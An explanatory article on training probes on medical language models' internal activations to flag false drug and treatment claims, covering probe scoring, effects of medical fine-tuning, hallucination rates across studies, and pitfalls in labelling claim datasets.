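# Using a medical language model's internal activations to flag unreliable drug and treatment claims

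## What a probe reads inside a medical language model

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A medical language model is usually a general model trained further on medical material so that it answers questions about diagnoses, drugs and treatments more accurately. Such models still make errors, and the errors read as smoothly as the correct answers. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to catch false statements by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a statement is true based on the numbers a model computes while processing it. In medicine, the hope is that software could flag an unreliable drug or treatment claim before a clinician acts on it.

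### One drug claim on its way through a model

When a medical language model reads the false claim "Amoxicillin treats influenza" (amoxicillin is an antibiotic, and influenza is a virus), it first splits the sentence into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. A drug name often takes several tokens. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) examined two models in which each vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

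As *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) explains, each layer takes in a token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total that each token carries from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Part of the computation is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The rest works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

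The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. If the amoxicillin claim takes eight tokens, a 32-layer model computes 256 hidden states for it, about a million numbers, and a probe typically reads only one of these hidden states. The token position matters because a hidden state at "Amoxicillin" can't depend on the disease, which comes later in the claim. Only hidden states from the last token of "influenza" onwards can depend on the whole claim.

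Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran an experiment to find which hidden states to read. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with a false statement placing Chicago in Canada, followed by space for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the statement true. They then copied single hidden states from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy shifted the verdict towards TRUE. Hidden states over the city's name and right before the verdict had an effect, as expected. A group over the statement's last word and full stop also had an effect, and Marks and Tegmark went on to look for truth there.

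A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. For one of their two models, OPT-6.7b, Azaria and Mitchell got 71% accuracy from layer 20, but only about 65% from layer 16 and 64% from the last layer, which is mostly used to choose the next token. *MedProb* (2026) reports a similar rise in models that answer questions about medical images. Probes start at about 50% at layer 0, which is no better than guessing, and peak at 80.4% at layer 28 of the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at 79.5% at layer 22 of the medical model MedVLThinker-7B. In MedVLThinker-7B, accuracy declines after that layer.

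### Why a fluent output can be false

Azaria and Mitchell offer three reasons why a model produces falsehoods even if its hidden states carry information about truth. The main one is that the model writes one token at a time and cannot take any back. Their example is a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Each word was a likely choice when the model made it, but few true endings remain, and GPT-4 finished the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, which it isn't. The same problem arises in drug text. Once a sentence reads "the maximum daily dose is", a number has to follow, whether or not the training data contained it. The second reason is that a truth may have many possible wordings that split the probability among them, while a falsehood has one wording that is more likely than any single one of those. The third is that most systems draw the next token at random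 in proportion to its probability, so they occasionally draw a bad one.

Likely text is not always true. Marks and Tegmark found that, for plain statements of the form "this city is in this country", the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated with its truth at 0.85. When they inserted "not", the correlation fell to −0.63, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. Such negation is common in medical text, especially in contraindications and warnings.

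Li and colleagues found that a probe on LLaMA-7B's hidden states was 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Some of that gap probably comes from the comparison itself, since guessing gets about half the answers right when a probe sorts them into true and false, but not when the model writes its own. A fairer comparison is to ask the model whether a given answer is correct and use the probability it assigns to "Yes". In medical question answering, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, found that this simple method did as well as their probe.

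A model's hidden states are also unlikely to reveal errors it learned from its training text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that models trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors. If the training text often repeats an outdated dose, the model is unlikely to represent that dose differently from a correct one.

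### Probes and how to score them

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results. A high total means "probably true". Training finds weights that work on statements with known labels. These weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, called the truth direction, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. The veracity signal is whatever makes this separation possible, linear or not.

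Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Six claims with invented probe scores can illustrate this measure.

| Claim | Actually | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin treats type 2 diabetes | true | 0.91 |
| Levothyroxine treats hypothyroidism | true | 0.78 |
| Amoxicillin treats influenza | false | 0.62 |
| Allopurinol prevents gout attacks | true | 0.40 |
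| Insulin treats hypoglycaemia | false | 0.25 |
| Warfarin treats haemophilia | false | 0.10 |

Three true and three false claims make nine true-false pairs. The true claim has the higher score in eight of them, all except the pair of allopurinol and amoxicillin. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim outscores a randomly chosen false one, so here it is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

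AUROC depends only on the order in which the scores rank the claims. Halving every score in the table would turn 0.91 into 0.455 but leave the AUROC at 0.89. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being true, and it doesn't determine what threshold to use for a warning. In this table, a threshold of 0.5 would let the influenza claim through and raise a false alarm about allopurinol.

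### The first truth probes, 2022 to 2023

The early work used models that are now several generations old and statements about cities, companies and chemical elements rather than drugs. But its ideas and disputes still shape the medical studies.

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in December 2022. The method needs no labels, so human labelling mistakes cannot affect the probe. It takes pairs of statements that cannot both be true, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no", and looks for a direction in the model's activations along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. But the statements can also differ in ways unrelated to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency test, and reported experiments in which the method found some other prominent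 feature instead.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, each labeled true or false. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, so that hydrogen, for example, got the atomic number 34. They trained their probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to keep it from merely learning the subject matter. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model, while prompting the model with a few worked examples and asking for a verdict never exceeded 56%. Testing on an unseen topic did not expose every weakness. Marks and Tegmark report that Levinstein and Herrmann found these probes failing on statements that contained the word "not".

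Li and colleagues not only read hidden states but also changed them, which is now called steering. They trained a separate probe for each attention head, one of the parallel units in the attention step. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3% accuracy. They then shifted the outputs of the best heads in the truthful direction while the model was writing. This raised the Alpaca model's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. That is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that shifting activations in this direction changes what the model writes.

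Marks and Tegmark made the fullest case for a *linear* truth direction. They built sets of short, uncontroversial statements and checked whether a probe trained on one set worked on another. To rule out that a probe was detecting likely text, they added non-factual passages with likely and unlikely endings. They also found that a very simple probe, whose direction is the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones, generalised about as well as the others. However, they concluded that the linear structure appears only "at sufficient scale". In LLaMA-2-13B, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", so a probe trained on one set would label the other backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the directions aligned. Mishra and colleagues tested their medical probes on models of 2 to 8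 billion parameters, well below the size at which this problem went away.

### Domain adaptation

Nearly all of that early work probed general models. Medical software often runs on a model adapted for medicine, and adaptation changes the weights that produce the hidden states.

Domain adaptation takes several forms. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) defines continued pretraining as further next-token training on text from the target field, such as biomedical papers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example questions paired with the answers they want. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes combining the two as the typical approach for medical models, but many models are trained differently. ChatDoctor, for example, had only supervised fine-tuning, on conversations between patients and doctors, according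 to the overview in *Do No Harm?* (2026).

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources needed for the training. Developers freeze the original weights and learn a correction that has far fewer parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has almost 17 million entries, a rank-8 correction is the product of two thin matrices with about 65,000 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. *OpenMedQ* (2026), a model for medical images and text, uses such adapters on LLaMA-7B. Training so few parameters can still change the hidden states substantially. Model merging combines the weights of two models with the same architecture, for example by averaging them, and needs no further training. Developers often use it to recover general abilities that specialised training has weakened.

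The table gives the parentage of some well-known medical models, from Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues and, for MedGemma, Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025).

| Medical model | Base model | Medical training |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | Mistral | Continued pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 | The same, with clinical guidelines added |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Continued pretraining on medical images with text, then distillation and reinforcement learning |
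| MedGemma 27B (text only) | Gemma 3 27B | Distillation and reinforcement learning only |
| Apertus-70B-MeditronFO | Apertus-70B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning |

Distillation means training on the answers and token probabilities of a larger "teacher" model, and reinforcement learning means rewarding good outputs. MedGemma 27B therefore had no continued pretraining on medical text, and a finding about a model that did, like BioMistral, may not carry over to it. Its base model is also less clear than the table suggests. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues list the instruction-tuned Gemma 3, but Google describes the ordinary Gemma 3 post-training recipe with medical data mixed in. That would mean the two models were trained separately from the same pretrained model, which would complicate using them to compare hidden states before and after medical training.

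The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter successor to MedGemma that also handles CT and MRI volumes. Google has since released MedGemma 2, on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) describes it as Google's most advanced open model for health. It builds on Gemma 4, and its small version answers 82.3% of the exam questions in the MedQA benchmark correctly, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). The published probing studies all used older models. They had to use open ones because a probe needs the hidden states, which outsiders cannot get from a model whose weights are not public, such as Google's Med-Gemini.

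### The two questions

There are two ways to test whether the veracity signal survives medical training, and they can give different answers. One is to train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the medical model. This frozen probe works only if the truth direction has stayed roughly where it was. The other is to train a new probe on the medical model, called a refitted probe, which needs only that the information is still present somewhere in the activations. There are early hints on both, though neither comes from plain-text claims about drugs. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scored the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct for truthfulness using only 292 general examples, and reports that the scores remained useful in LLaVA-Med, a medical image-and-text model. *MedProb* trained probes on matched pairs of general and medical models and found no consistent advantage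 for the medical models.

The other question is whether the signal is good enough to warn a clinician, and researchers disagree about what the signal is. Marks and Tegmark interpret it as a representation of truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that it depends on superficial resemblance to text the model has seen. Mishra and colleagues take a position between these two. Their medical probes still performed fairly well when the wording or the specialty changed, but lost 0.21 AUROC on average when the questions came from a different medical exam, and clinicians' questions don't come from exams.

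## What medical models get wrong and what medical training changes

Some dangerous errors contain no false claim, so a probe that separates true claims from false ones can't catch them. Suppose a patient has strep throat and a recorded penicillin allergy. Recommending amoxicillin would be a serious mistake, even though "amoxicillin treats strep throat" is true. If the patient also takes warfarin and the model picks a different antibiotic without mentioning that the two drugs interact, every sentence it wrote may be correct.

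### The errors a monitor would have to catch

Researchers usually call all such errors hallucinations, but they don't agree on what the word covers. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026), a review of the literature up to July 2026, found that researchers use it for invented content, factual errors, departures from a source text, faulty reasoning and false citations. Only five of the 21 sources in the review were empirical studies, and the rest were reviews or opinion.

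A list of error types is more useful than a definition for designing a monitor. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical errors into seven categories. The examples in the table are illustrations, except the last, which comes from the paper.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| False or outdated medical facts | A wrong indication, or a dose that a newer guideline has replaced |
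| Incorrect, misrepresented or fabricated citations | A trial that never took place |
| Faulty reasoning | The right kidney test result and the right dosing rule, but the wrong dose |
| Neglect, distortion or fabrication of the context provided | Amoxicillin despite the recorded allergy |
| Harmful or unsafe recommendations | Two drugs that interact dangerously |
| Failure to follow instructions | Three drugs when the clinician asked for one |
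| Other inaccuracies | Conflating gender and biological sex |

The categories overlap, since the amoxicillin recommendation both neglects the context and is unsafe. They also differ in what a monitor needs to catch them. A wrong indication, an obsolete dose and an assertion that a certain trial took place are all atomic claims, short statements that one can judge on their own. To catch neglected context, a monitor also needs the patient's record. An omission has no tokens, so a probe has no hidden state to read it from. This gap matters for drug safety. Heydari and Alavi summarise a 2025 comparison of eight AI systems on four clinical pharmacy cases, in which 75% of the systems overlooked contraindications.

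Some errors start with the user. *MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of "hallucination traps", many of which rest on a false premise. One question asks for a tumour patient's "CRHI", an index that doesn't exist, and how it should guide treatment. Another involves an invented drug, Neurostatin. A model that answers smoothly has accepted the premise, and a probe trained only on true and false statements has no label for a sentence about a drug that doesn't exist.

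### Error rates in recent studies

Lu and colleagues built the 4,695 test cases in MHB by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite realistic patient conversations, or write questions about published case reports, so that each contained a trap. In one conversation, a patient reports severe chest pain and sweating, the assistant attributes the symptoms to stress, and the patient asks how best to rest. Gemini also drafted criteria for a good answer, such as not recommending home rest alone. At least two physicians from a panel of 60 licensed physicians checked each case and sent it back if the criteria didn't fit the trap. In the chest pain case, they corrected one criterion from advising medical attention if the symptoms persisted to urging emergency care for a possible heart attack. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers. A model's hallucination rate is the share of the 20,288 criteria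 that it failed.

Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the six models but still failed 29.1% of the criteria, while Qwen3-235B did worst, failing 59.0%. The ranking depended on the task. Between conversations and case reports, the failure rate rose from 16.5% to 34.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 35.7% to 53.3% for GPT-4.1, but fell from 45.4% to 36.0% for DeepSeek-R1. In conversations, non-existent entities and fabricated sources misled most models. On case reports, several models did badly on traps that invite them to misstate established facts, such as a drug's approved indications. This kind of error is the closest to the claims a drug monitor would check.

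These numbers have several limitations. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps and also had the lowest rate on the case reports, 32.3%, and the two may be related. DeepSeek-R1 graded its own answers as well as the other models'. The score also ignores severity, so a missed heart attack can count the same as a missing remark about kidney function. All six models date from 2025 and have newer successors. Lu and colleagues expect the weaknesses to persist even as the rankings change, but they didn't test the newer models.

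Pan and colleagues tested 15 models, also from 2024 and 2025, on 131 prompts. An 80-person team had collected the prompts in an earlier exercise, and a physician kept those that had reliably made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate. An automatic detector made of several OpenAI models, with one checker for each of the seven categories, then checked the answers. The detector was right on 81.9% of 260 cases with known labels.

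It found a hallucination in 62.6% of answers from proprietary models and 72.5% of answers from open ones. The average over all 15 models is about 67%. The paper's headline figure is 74%, probably because of a statistical correction for the detector's own errors. False or outdated facts were the most common problem, at 29% for proprietary models and 49% for open ones. Models that write out their reasoning before answering hallucinated slightly more often overall than the others (68.7% against 64.7%). They made more errors of logic, context and citation, apparently because an early false premise carried through the rest of the reasoning, but gave fewer unsafe recommendations.

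Rates in clinical note-taking can be far lower. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from notes that language models generated in 18 experimental set-ups. They measured a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Omissions, which a probe can't detect, were more than twice as frequent as hallucinations. They brought major errors below the rates earlier work reported for human note-takers by changing the prompts and the workflow.

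### Why the rates differ so much

Published hallucination rates vary widely even within one task. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6%.

The reported rates vary partly because the studies counted different units. Asgari and colleagues counted sentences, Lu and colleagues counted grading criteria, and Pan and colleagues counted whole answers, which fail if they contain a single error. At a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination, assuming errors are independent. The same model's rate is therefore more than twenty times higher when measured per note instead of per sentence.

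Error rates also depend on the prompts. Pan and colleagues used questions that two models had already failed, and Lu and colleagues wrote prompts designed to trick the models, so their rates would overstate the share of errors in ordinary use. A rate from routine notes, however, would understate how often a model fails when a patient asks about a drug that doesn't exist.

The type of task also matters. A model that summarises a consultation has the facts in its input, while a model that recommends a treatment has to supply medical knowledge and apply it to the patient. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports tests of six language models on treatment for acute stroke. Working alone, the models had a mean hallucination rate of 33.6% and a mean omission rate of 38.5%. A framework that split the reasoning among several cooperating agents lowered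 these to 20.6% and 24.5%, still far above the rates in Asgari and colleagues' notes.

Models can still hallucinate when they have the source text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* compares models that summarise reports of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blood vessel in the brain. It gives hallucination rates for four models, all between 23% and 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned which side of the body the vessel was on, and another 31% concerned which vessel the doctors had reopened. The examples include errors by both Mistral-7B and its medical version, BioMistral-7B.

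Finally, hallucination rates depend on how hallucination is defined. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports an automated check of cancer research summaries in which plain-language summaries by human experts had a hallucination rate of 40.6%, against 9.6% for scientific summaries by a model. The experts had added background that lay readers need, and the method counted material missing from the source as a hallucination. The two sets of summaries also came from different datasets. A probe for truth would ideally leave such additions unflagged, so this kind of hallucination rate doesn't indicate how many warnings the probe should raise.

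### Medical models against their base models

Models with more medical training often make fewer errors on medical exam questions. The evidence on whether they are more truthful is mixed, and many comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training.

Heydari and Alavi cite a 2025 evaluation in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.9% and MedGemma 61.9%. This is a good reason not to trust a model just because its name includes "medical". But we can't tell from the gap what medical training did, because Google didn't build MedGemma from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

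Pan and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B alongside Gemma-3-27B. MedGemma hallucinated less in every category, with an overall rate of 65.1%, which is the most encouraging result for medical training in this literature. When they pooled MedGemma with a second medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1, the advantage over general models shrank. The medical models had a rate of 64% and the general models 67%, a difference of about four prompts out of 131. MedGemma's knowledge also proved fragile. When they changed the instructions of the MedQA exam to say that more than one option could be correct, the scores of MedGemma and Gemma 3 both fell by more than 35%.

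To study false premises, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, took 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as that chelation therapy treats cancer. They asked about each claim directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and in a form that presupposed it ("How does X cause Y?"). One author then classed every answer as denying the claim, supporting it or neutral.

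| Models | Supported the claim, direct question | Supported the claim, presupposing question |
|---|---|---|
| Four general models | 10% | 31% |
| Medically adapted models | 17% | 27% |

The wording of the question had a larger effect than medical training. The general models gave only 48 answers to each form of the question, so 10% is about five answers. The differences between the two rows are therefore too small to show that either group is safer. The presupposing questions moved both groups in the same direction. All four general models denied that vaccines contain microchips when asked for the evidence, but two of them, Alpaca and Flan T5, produced technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain them.

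Jia and colleagues also traced the claims to the models' training text. They estimated that in Dolma, a large open collection, 66% of the documents taking a side supported magnet therapy for arthritis, and 61% supported a link between fluoride and cancer. None of the three instruction-tuned models with open training data denied either claim. The share of documents supporting a claim predicted the models' answers better than the number of them did. For example, Dolma has an estimated 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism, but more that reject the link. A probe is unlikely to catch errors that a model learned in this way.

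Medical training can also make a model less likely to abstain when it is unsure. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar et al., 2025) tested 13 models on 28,800 samples in 15 languages. Its hallucination tests used multiple-choice questions with a confident but wrong hint, nonsensical health questions, and questions whose right answer was "none of the above". Medical models generally did worse than large general ones. The researchers then told the models to abstain if unsure and measured how often they did so rather than answer wrongly. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the three medical models averaged between 40% and 42%. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a general model less than half their size, reached 74%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached almost 95%.

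This large gap would matter to clinicians, who can handle an "unsure" answer more easily than a wrong dose. But CLINIC did not include the medical models' own base models, so it can't show whether medical training caused the gap. The medical models may have lost some of their ability to follow instructions during training, or their base models may already have been poor at abstaining.

The older *BioMistral* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2024) compares a medical model with its actual base. Labrak and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct further on 3 billion tokens of biomedical papers. With three worked examples in the prompt, the resulting model beat its base on eight of ten medical exam tasks. Its average was still lower, 50.3% against 51.2%, because accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks for yes, no or maybe answers about research abstracts, fell from 72.2% to 37.6%. Fine-tuning on the exam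 tasks raised it to 77.5%, slightly above the base model after the same fine-tuning. The biomedical training had evidently not erased the knowledge needed for PubMedQA. A merge of the two models also scored 68.1% on it without any fine-tuning on the exam tasks.

BioMistral did well on other measures. Its calibration, the agreement between its stated probabilities and how often it was right, improved in most languages but worsened in Chinese. It also scored higher on the health-related questions in TruthfulQA than the other models Labrak and colleagues tested. Scores on those questions depended partly on the prompt, since models did better when it told them they were being tested for truthfulness and worse when it resembled a real user's question.

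The most systematic before-and-after test is on very small models. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) used low-rank adapters to adapt three models to each of healthcare, law and finance, giving nine model-domain pairs, and ran each configuration with three random seeds. The healthcare data were 9,502 examples from MedQA and PubMedQA. The outcome measure was a version of TruthfulQA in which the model is given several true and false answers and the score is the share of its probability that falls on the true ones.

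| Model | Score before | Change after healthcare | Change after finance | Change after law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1B | 0.374 | −0.007 | −0.020 | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.434 | −0.026 | +0.021 | +0.022 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.531 | −0.069 | −0.056 | −0.008 |

Paramkusham repeated the training with deliberately misleading sentences and other perturbations in the data, and the results changed by no more than 0.01. Across both versions, Gemma-2 2B's score fell by 0.056 to 0.069, or 10% to 13%, after healthcare and finance training, while TinyLlama's hardly changed.

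All three models became less truthful after healthcare training, and those with higher starting scores lost more. With only three models, that pattern could be chance, though TinyLlama may have had little truthfulness to lose. Llama 3.2 1B became slightly more truthful after training on law or finance, so adaptation doesn't always reduce truthfulness. Paramkusham ran no significance tests, but the drop for Gemma-2 2B is several times the variation between seeds.

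These numbers do not establish that drug errors increased, because most of TruthfulQA has nothing to do with medicine. A model could get worse at rejecting popular myths while getting more accurate about doses. The training used short exam answers, so the result may not apply to models like BioMistral that were trained on millions of pages of research. The score also measures only the model's outputs, so its hidden states may still contain the information that a probe needs even if the score falls.

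### Do new facts encourage invention?

A popular explanation for such losses is that when developers fine-tune a model to answer questions about facts it doesn't know, it learns the facts but also a habit of answering without a basis. Medical training seems especially likely to have this effect, since its purpose is often to add knowledge.

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gekhman and colleagues (2024) for this idea and reports non-medical experiments that bear on it. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors raised its accuracy on new questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%. Its accuracy fell by 13.9 points on TruthfulQA and by 9.8 points on HaluEval, where a model has to pick out the hallucinated one of two answers. Training on chemistry questions or on instructions in Galician reduced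 factuality less, as one would expect if learning new facts caused the drop.

But the model also lost 19.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 9.4 points on a test of following instructions. These losses look more like catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites older abilities, than the effect of a habit of inventing answers. Truthfulness may have been just one of the abilities that suffered.

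The remedy that Prashant and colleagues propose helps to tell the two explanations apart. During training, the loss L measures how badly the model predicts the current batch of examples, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move in response. They prove, under standard smoothness assumptions, that one training step can increase the loss on old tasks by at most

C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L,

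where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Unfamiliar facts produce a high loss, particularly at the start, and with an ordinary learning rate that is when a step can do the most damage. Their method, called FINCH, therefore makes η proportional to 1/√L. The main term then stays constant, and the model takes small steps while the material is new and larger ones once it has begun to learn it.

With FINCH, Qwen3-4B learned about the fictional authors roughly as well as before, reaching 83.3%, but lost only 2.6 points on TruthfulQA and gained 3.3 on HaluEval. A model can therefore learn the same new facts and lose much less truthfulness, which is evidence against the simple version of the explanation, in which the new facts themselves do the harm. How the training changes the weights matters a great deal. Low-rank adapters gave no protection in this experiment, as the model lost 16.4 points on TruthfulQA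 with them, more than with ordinary fine-tuning.

With FINCH, the model's stated confidence still became a less reliable guide to whether it was right, but the error score rose by 9.1 points instead of 14.7. Learning new facts may therefore still harm a model even when it forgets little of what it already knew.

For medicine, the explanation is plausible but poorly supported. Paramkusham's Gemma-2 2B lost nearly as much truthfulness after training on finance as after training on healthcare, and the study did not separate questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't. The loss could have come from learning new facts, forgetting old ones or learning to give very short answers. A direct test would fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on drug facts it already gets right and the other on drug facts it gets wrong, and then ask both about drugs that don't exist.

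## Choosing and labelling the medical claims

To train a probe, researchers need medical claims they already know to be true or false. Labelling thousands of claims by hand is slow, so researchers often generate them from a database. The probe then learns whatever separates the claims labelled true from those labelled false, which may be something other than whether they are true.

### A dataset built from DrugBank

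In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used DrugBank, a reference database of drugs, to build a dataset called Medical Indications. Every claim has the form "[drug] is (or is not) indicated for the treatment of [disease]". Besides true and false claims, the dataset has "neither" claims, in which the drug and the disease are both invented, so a model has no basis for treating them as true or false.

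| Class | Affirmative | Negated | Affirmative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1,522 | 1,439 | PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors |
| False | 1,419 | 1,523 | Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina |
| Neither | 478 | 522 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia |

To find correct drug-disease pairs, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran the first sentence of each drug's indication entry through two programs that recognise disease names. They kept a disease only if both programs marked it, and dropped pairs with names too rare to appear in a large word-frequency list. They made the incorrect pairs by matching each drug with a random disease whose name shared no words with any disease on the drug's own list.

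Because the dataset includes negated claims, a probe can't score well by detecting only whether a drug and a disease belong together. A correct pair, such as guaifenesin and coughs, gives a true claim without "not" and a false claim with it, and an incorrect pair does the reverse. A probe that detected only correct pairs would be right on 2,941 of the 5,903 true and false claims, or 49.8%. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also kept each claim and its negation together when they split the data into training and test sets, so a probe is never tested on the negation of a claim it was trained on.

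The invented names came from a program that learns which short letter sequences tend to follow each other in real names and then samples new ones. Removing names that a biomedical text program classified as chemicals cut the 500 invented drug names to 315, and a web search for real drugs with nearly the same spelling cut them to 243. Similar checks reduced 200 invented diseases to 131. Some names close to real ones remained, such as "candigemia", which is one letter away from candidemia, a real bloodstream infection. A model might process it as a misspelling instead of an unknown disease.

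### How the labels can mislead

"Indicated" usually means that a regulator has approved the drug for that use, which is narrower than "works" or "doctors prescribe it". US regulators have approved amitriptyline for depression but not for nerve pain, although doctors there often prescribe it for that. In the UK, nerve pain is a licensed use, so the same claim can be false in one country and true in another. The dataset's example of a true claim is also doubtful, because PR-104 is an experimental cancer drug that never reached the market, and a pharmacist would probably say it has no indications.

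The automatic extraction also adds errors. If DrugBank mentions a use only in the second sentence of an entry, that use is missing from the drug's list, and random pairing can produce a true claim labelled false. The check for shared words also misses synonyms, so a drug listed for hypertension could be paired with "high blood pressure" and the claim labelled false. These errors are probably rare because the pairing draws from hundreds of diseases.

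Even a modest amount of label noise limits the score a probe can get. Suppose a share *a* of the claims labelled false are really true, and a share *b* of those labelled true are really false. A probe that ranked every claim perfectly by its actual truth would then have a measured AUROC of

1 − (a + b)/2,

because a mislabelled claim wins only about half the comparisons it should win. With *a* at 6% and *b* at 4%, the ceiling is 0.95. This assumes that the errors are random. Systematic errors are worse, because the probe can learn them. If most experimental drugs carry the label true, for example, a probe may learn to accept claims about experimental drugs.

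Random pairing also makes the false claims too easy to spot. Zolpidem is a sleeping pill and angina is chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, so few models would think one treats the other. A more realistic error is "metformin is indicated for type 1 diabetes", because metformin is used for the closely related type 2 diabetes. Near-misses like this make a better test but are harder to label. The closer the wrong disease is to the right one, the more likely it is that some doctors do prescribe the drug for it, or that a guideline recommends it for some patients. Near-misses therefore need expert review, which is mostly unnecessary for random pairs.

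Multiple-choice exams are another source of false claims, and their wrong options, called distractors, are usually plausible. But a distractor can be the wrong answer to its question and still make a true claim on its own. For example, a question might ask for the best first treatment for high blood pressure in pregnancy, with labetalol as the answer and nifedipine as a distractor. Doctors use nifedipine for this too, so the claim "nifedipine treats high blood pressure in pregnancy" is true. Examiners also write distractors to catch students, whose mistakes may differ from a model's.

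A model's own errors most closely match the false claims a monitor would need to flag. The model assigned them enough probability to generate them, so a probe can't catch them just by detecting unlikely text. Labelling them takes a lot of work, because someone has to check each one, and a new model will make different errors. Researchers who use them should take the true claims from the same model's answers. If the true claims came from a drug reference instead, a probe could score well by telling the two writing styles apart.

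Labels can also go out of date. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad illustrate their method with DrugBank's entry for lepirudin, a blood thinner. The entry describes the drug as indicated for certain heart patients, but its manufacturer stopped making it in 2012. They obtained their copy of DrugBank in October 2024, so it lacks anything approved since then. A change in guidance can also make a true claim false while the model's weights stay the same. Each label should therefore include a date, a country and the version of the reference used.

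### What is true and what a model has learned

All these labels describe the world, but a probe reads a model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that most earlier work treated the two as interchangeable. Their own definitions depend on what the model learned in training, K. If P(φ | K) is the support that K gives to a claim φ, and ¬φ is the claim's negation, then for that model the claim is

- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
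- false if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- neither if both fall short,

where ζ and ξ are thresholds.

By this definition, a false claim can count as true for the model. The magnet therapy claims that many web pages support are likely examples. Labelling such a claim false is correct for clinical use, but it trains the probe to classify as false a hidden state that may look like those of true claims. One remedy is to train only on claims that the model classifies correctly when prompted. The test set should still include the claims it gets wrong, because clinicians most need warnings about those errors and leaving them out would make the probe look better than it is.

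Most truth probes have only two classes, which means assuming that P(φ | K) = 1 − P(¬φ | K). For a drug that was not in the model's training data, such as Alostat, the support might be 0.1 for a claim and 0.1 for its negation. A two-class probe can't represent this because its two probabilities must add up to one. A linear probe will still label the claim true or false, depending on whether the score it computes from the claim's hidden state is above or below the threshold.

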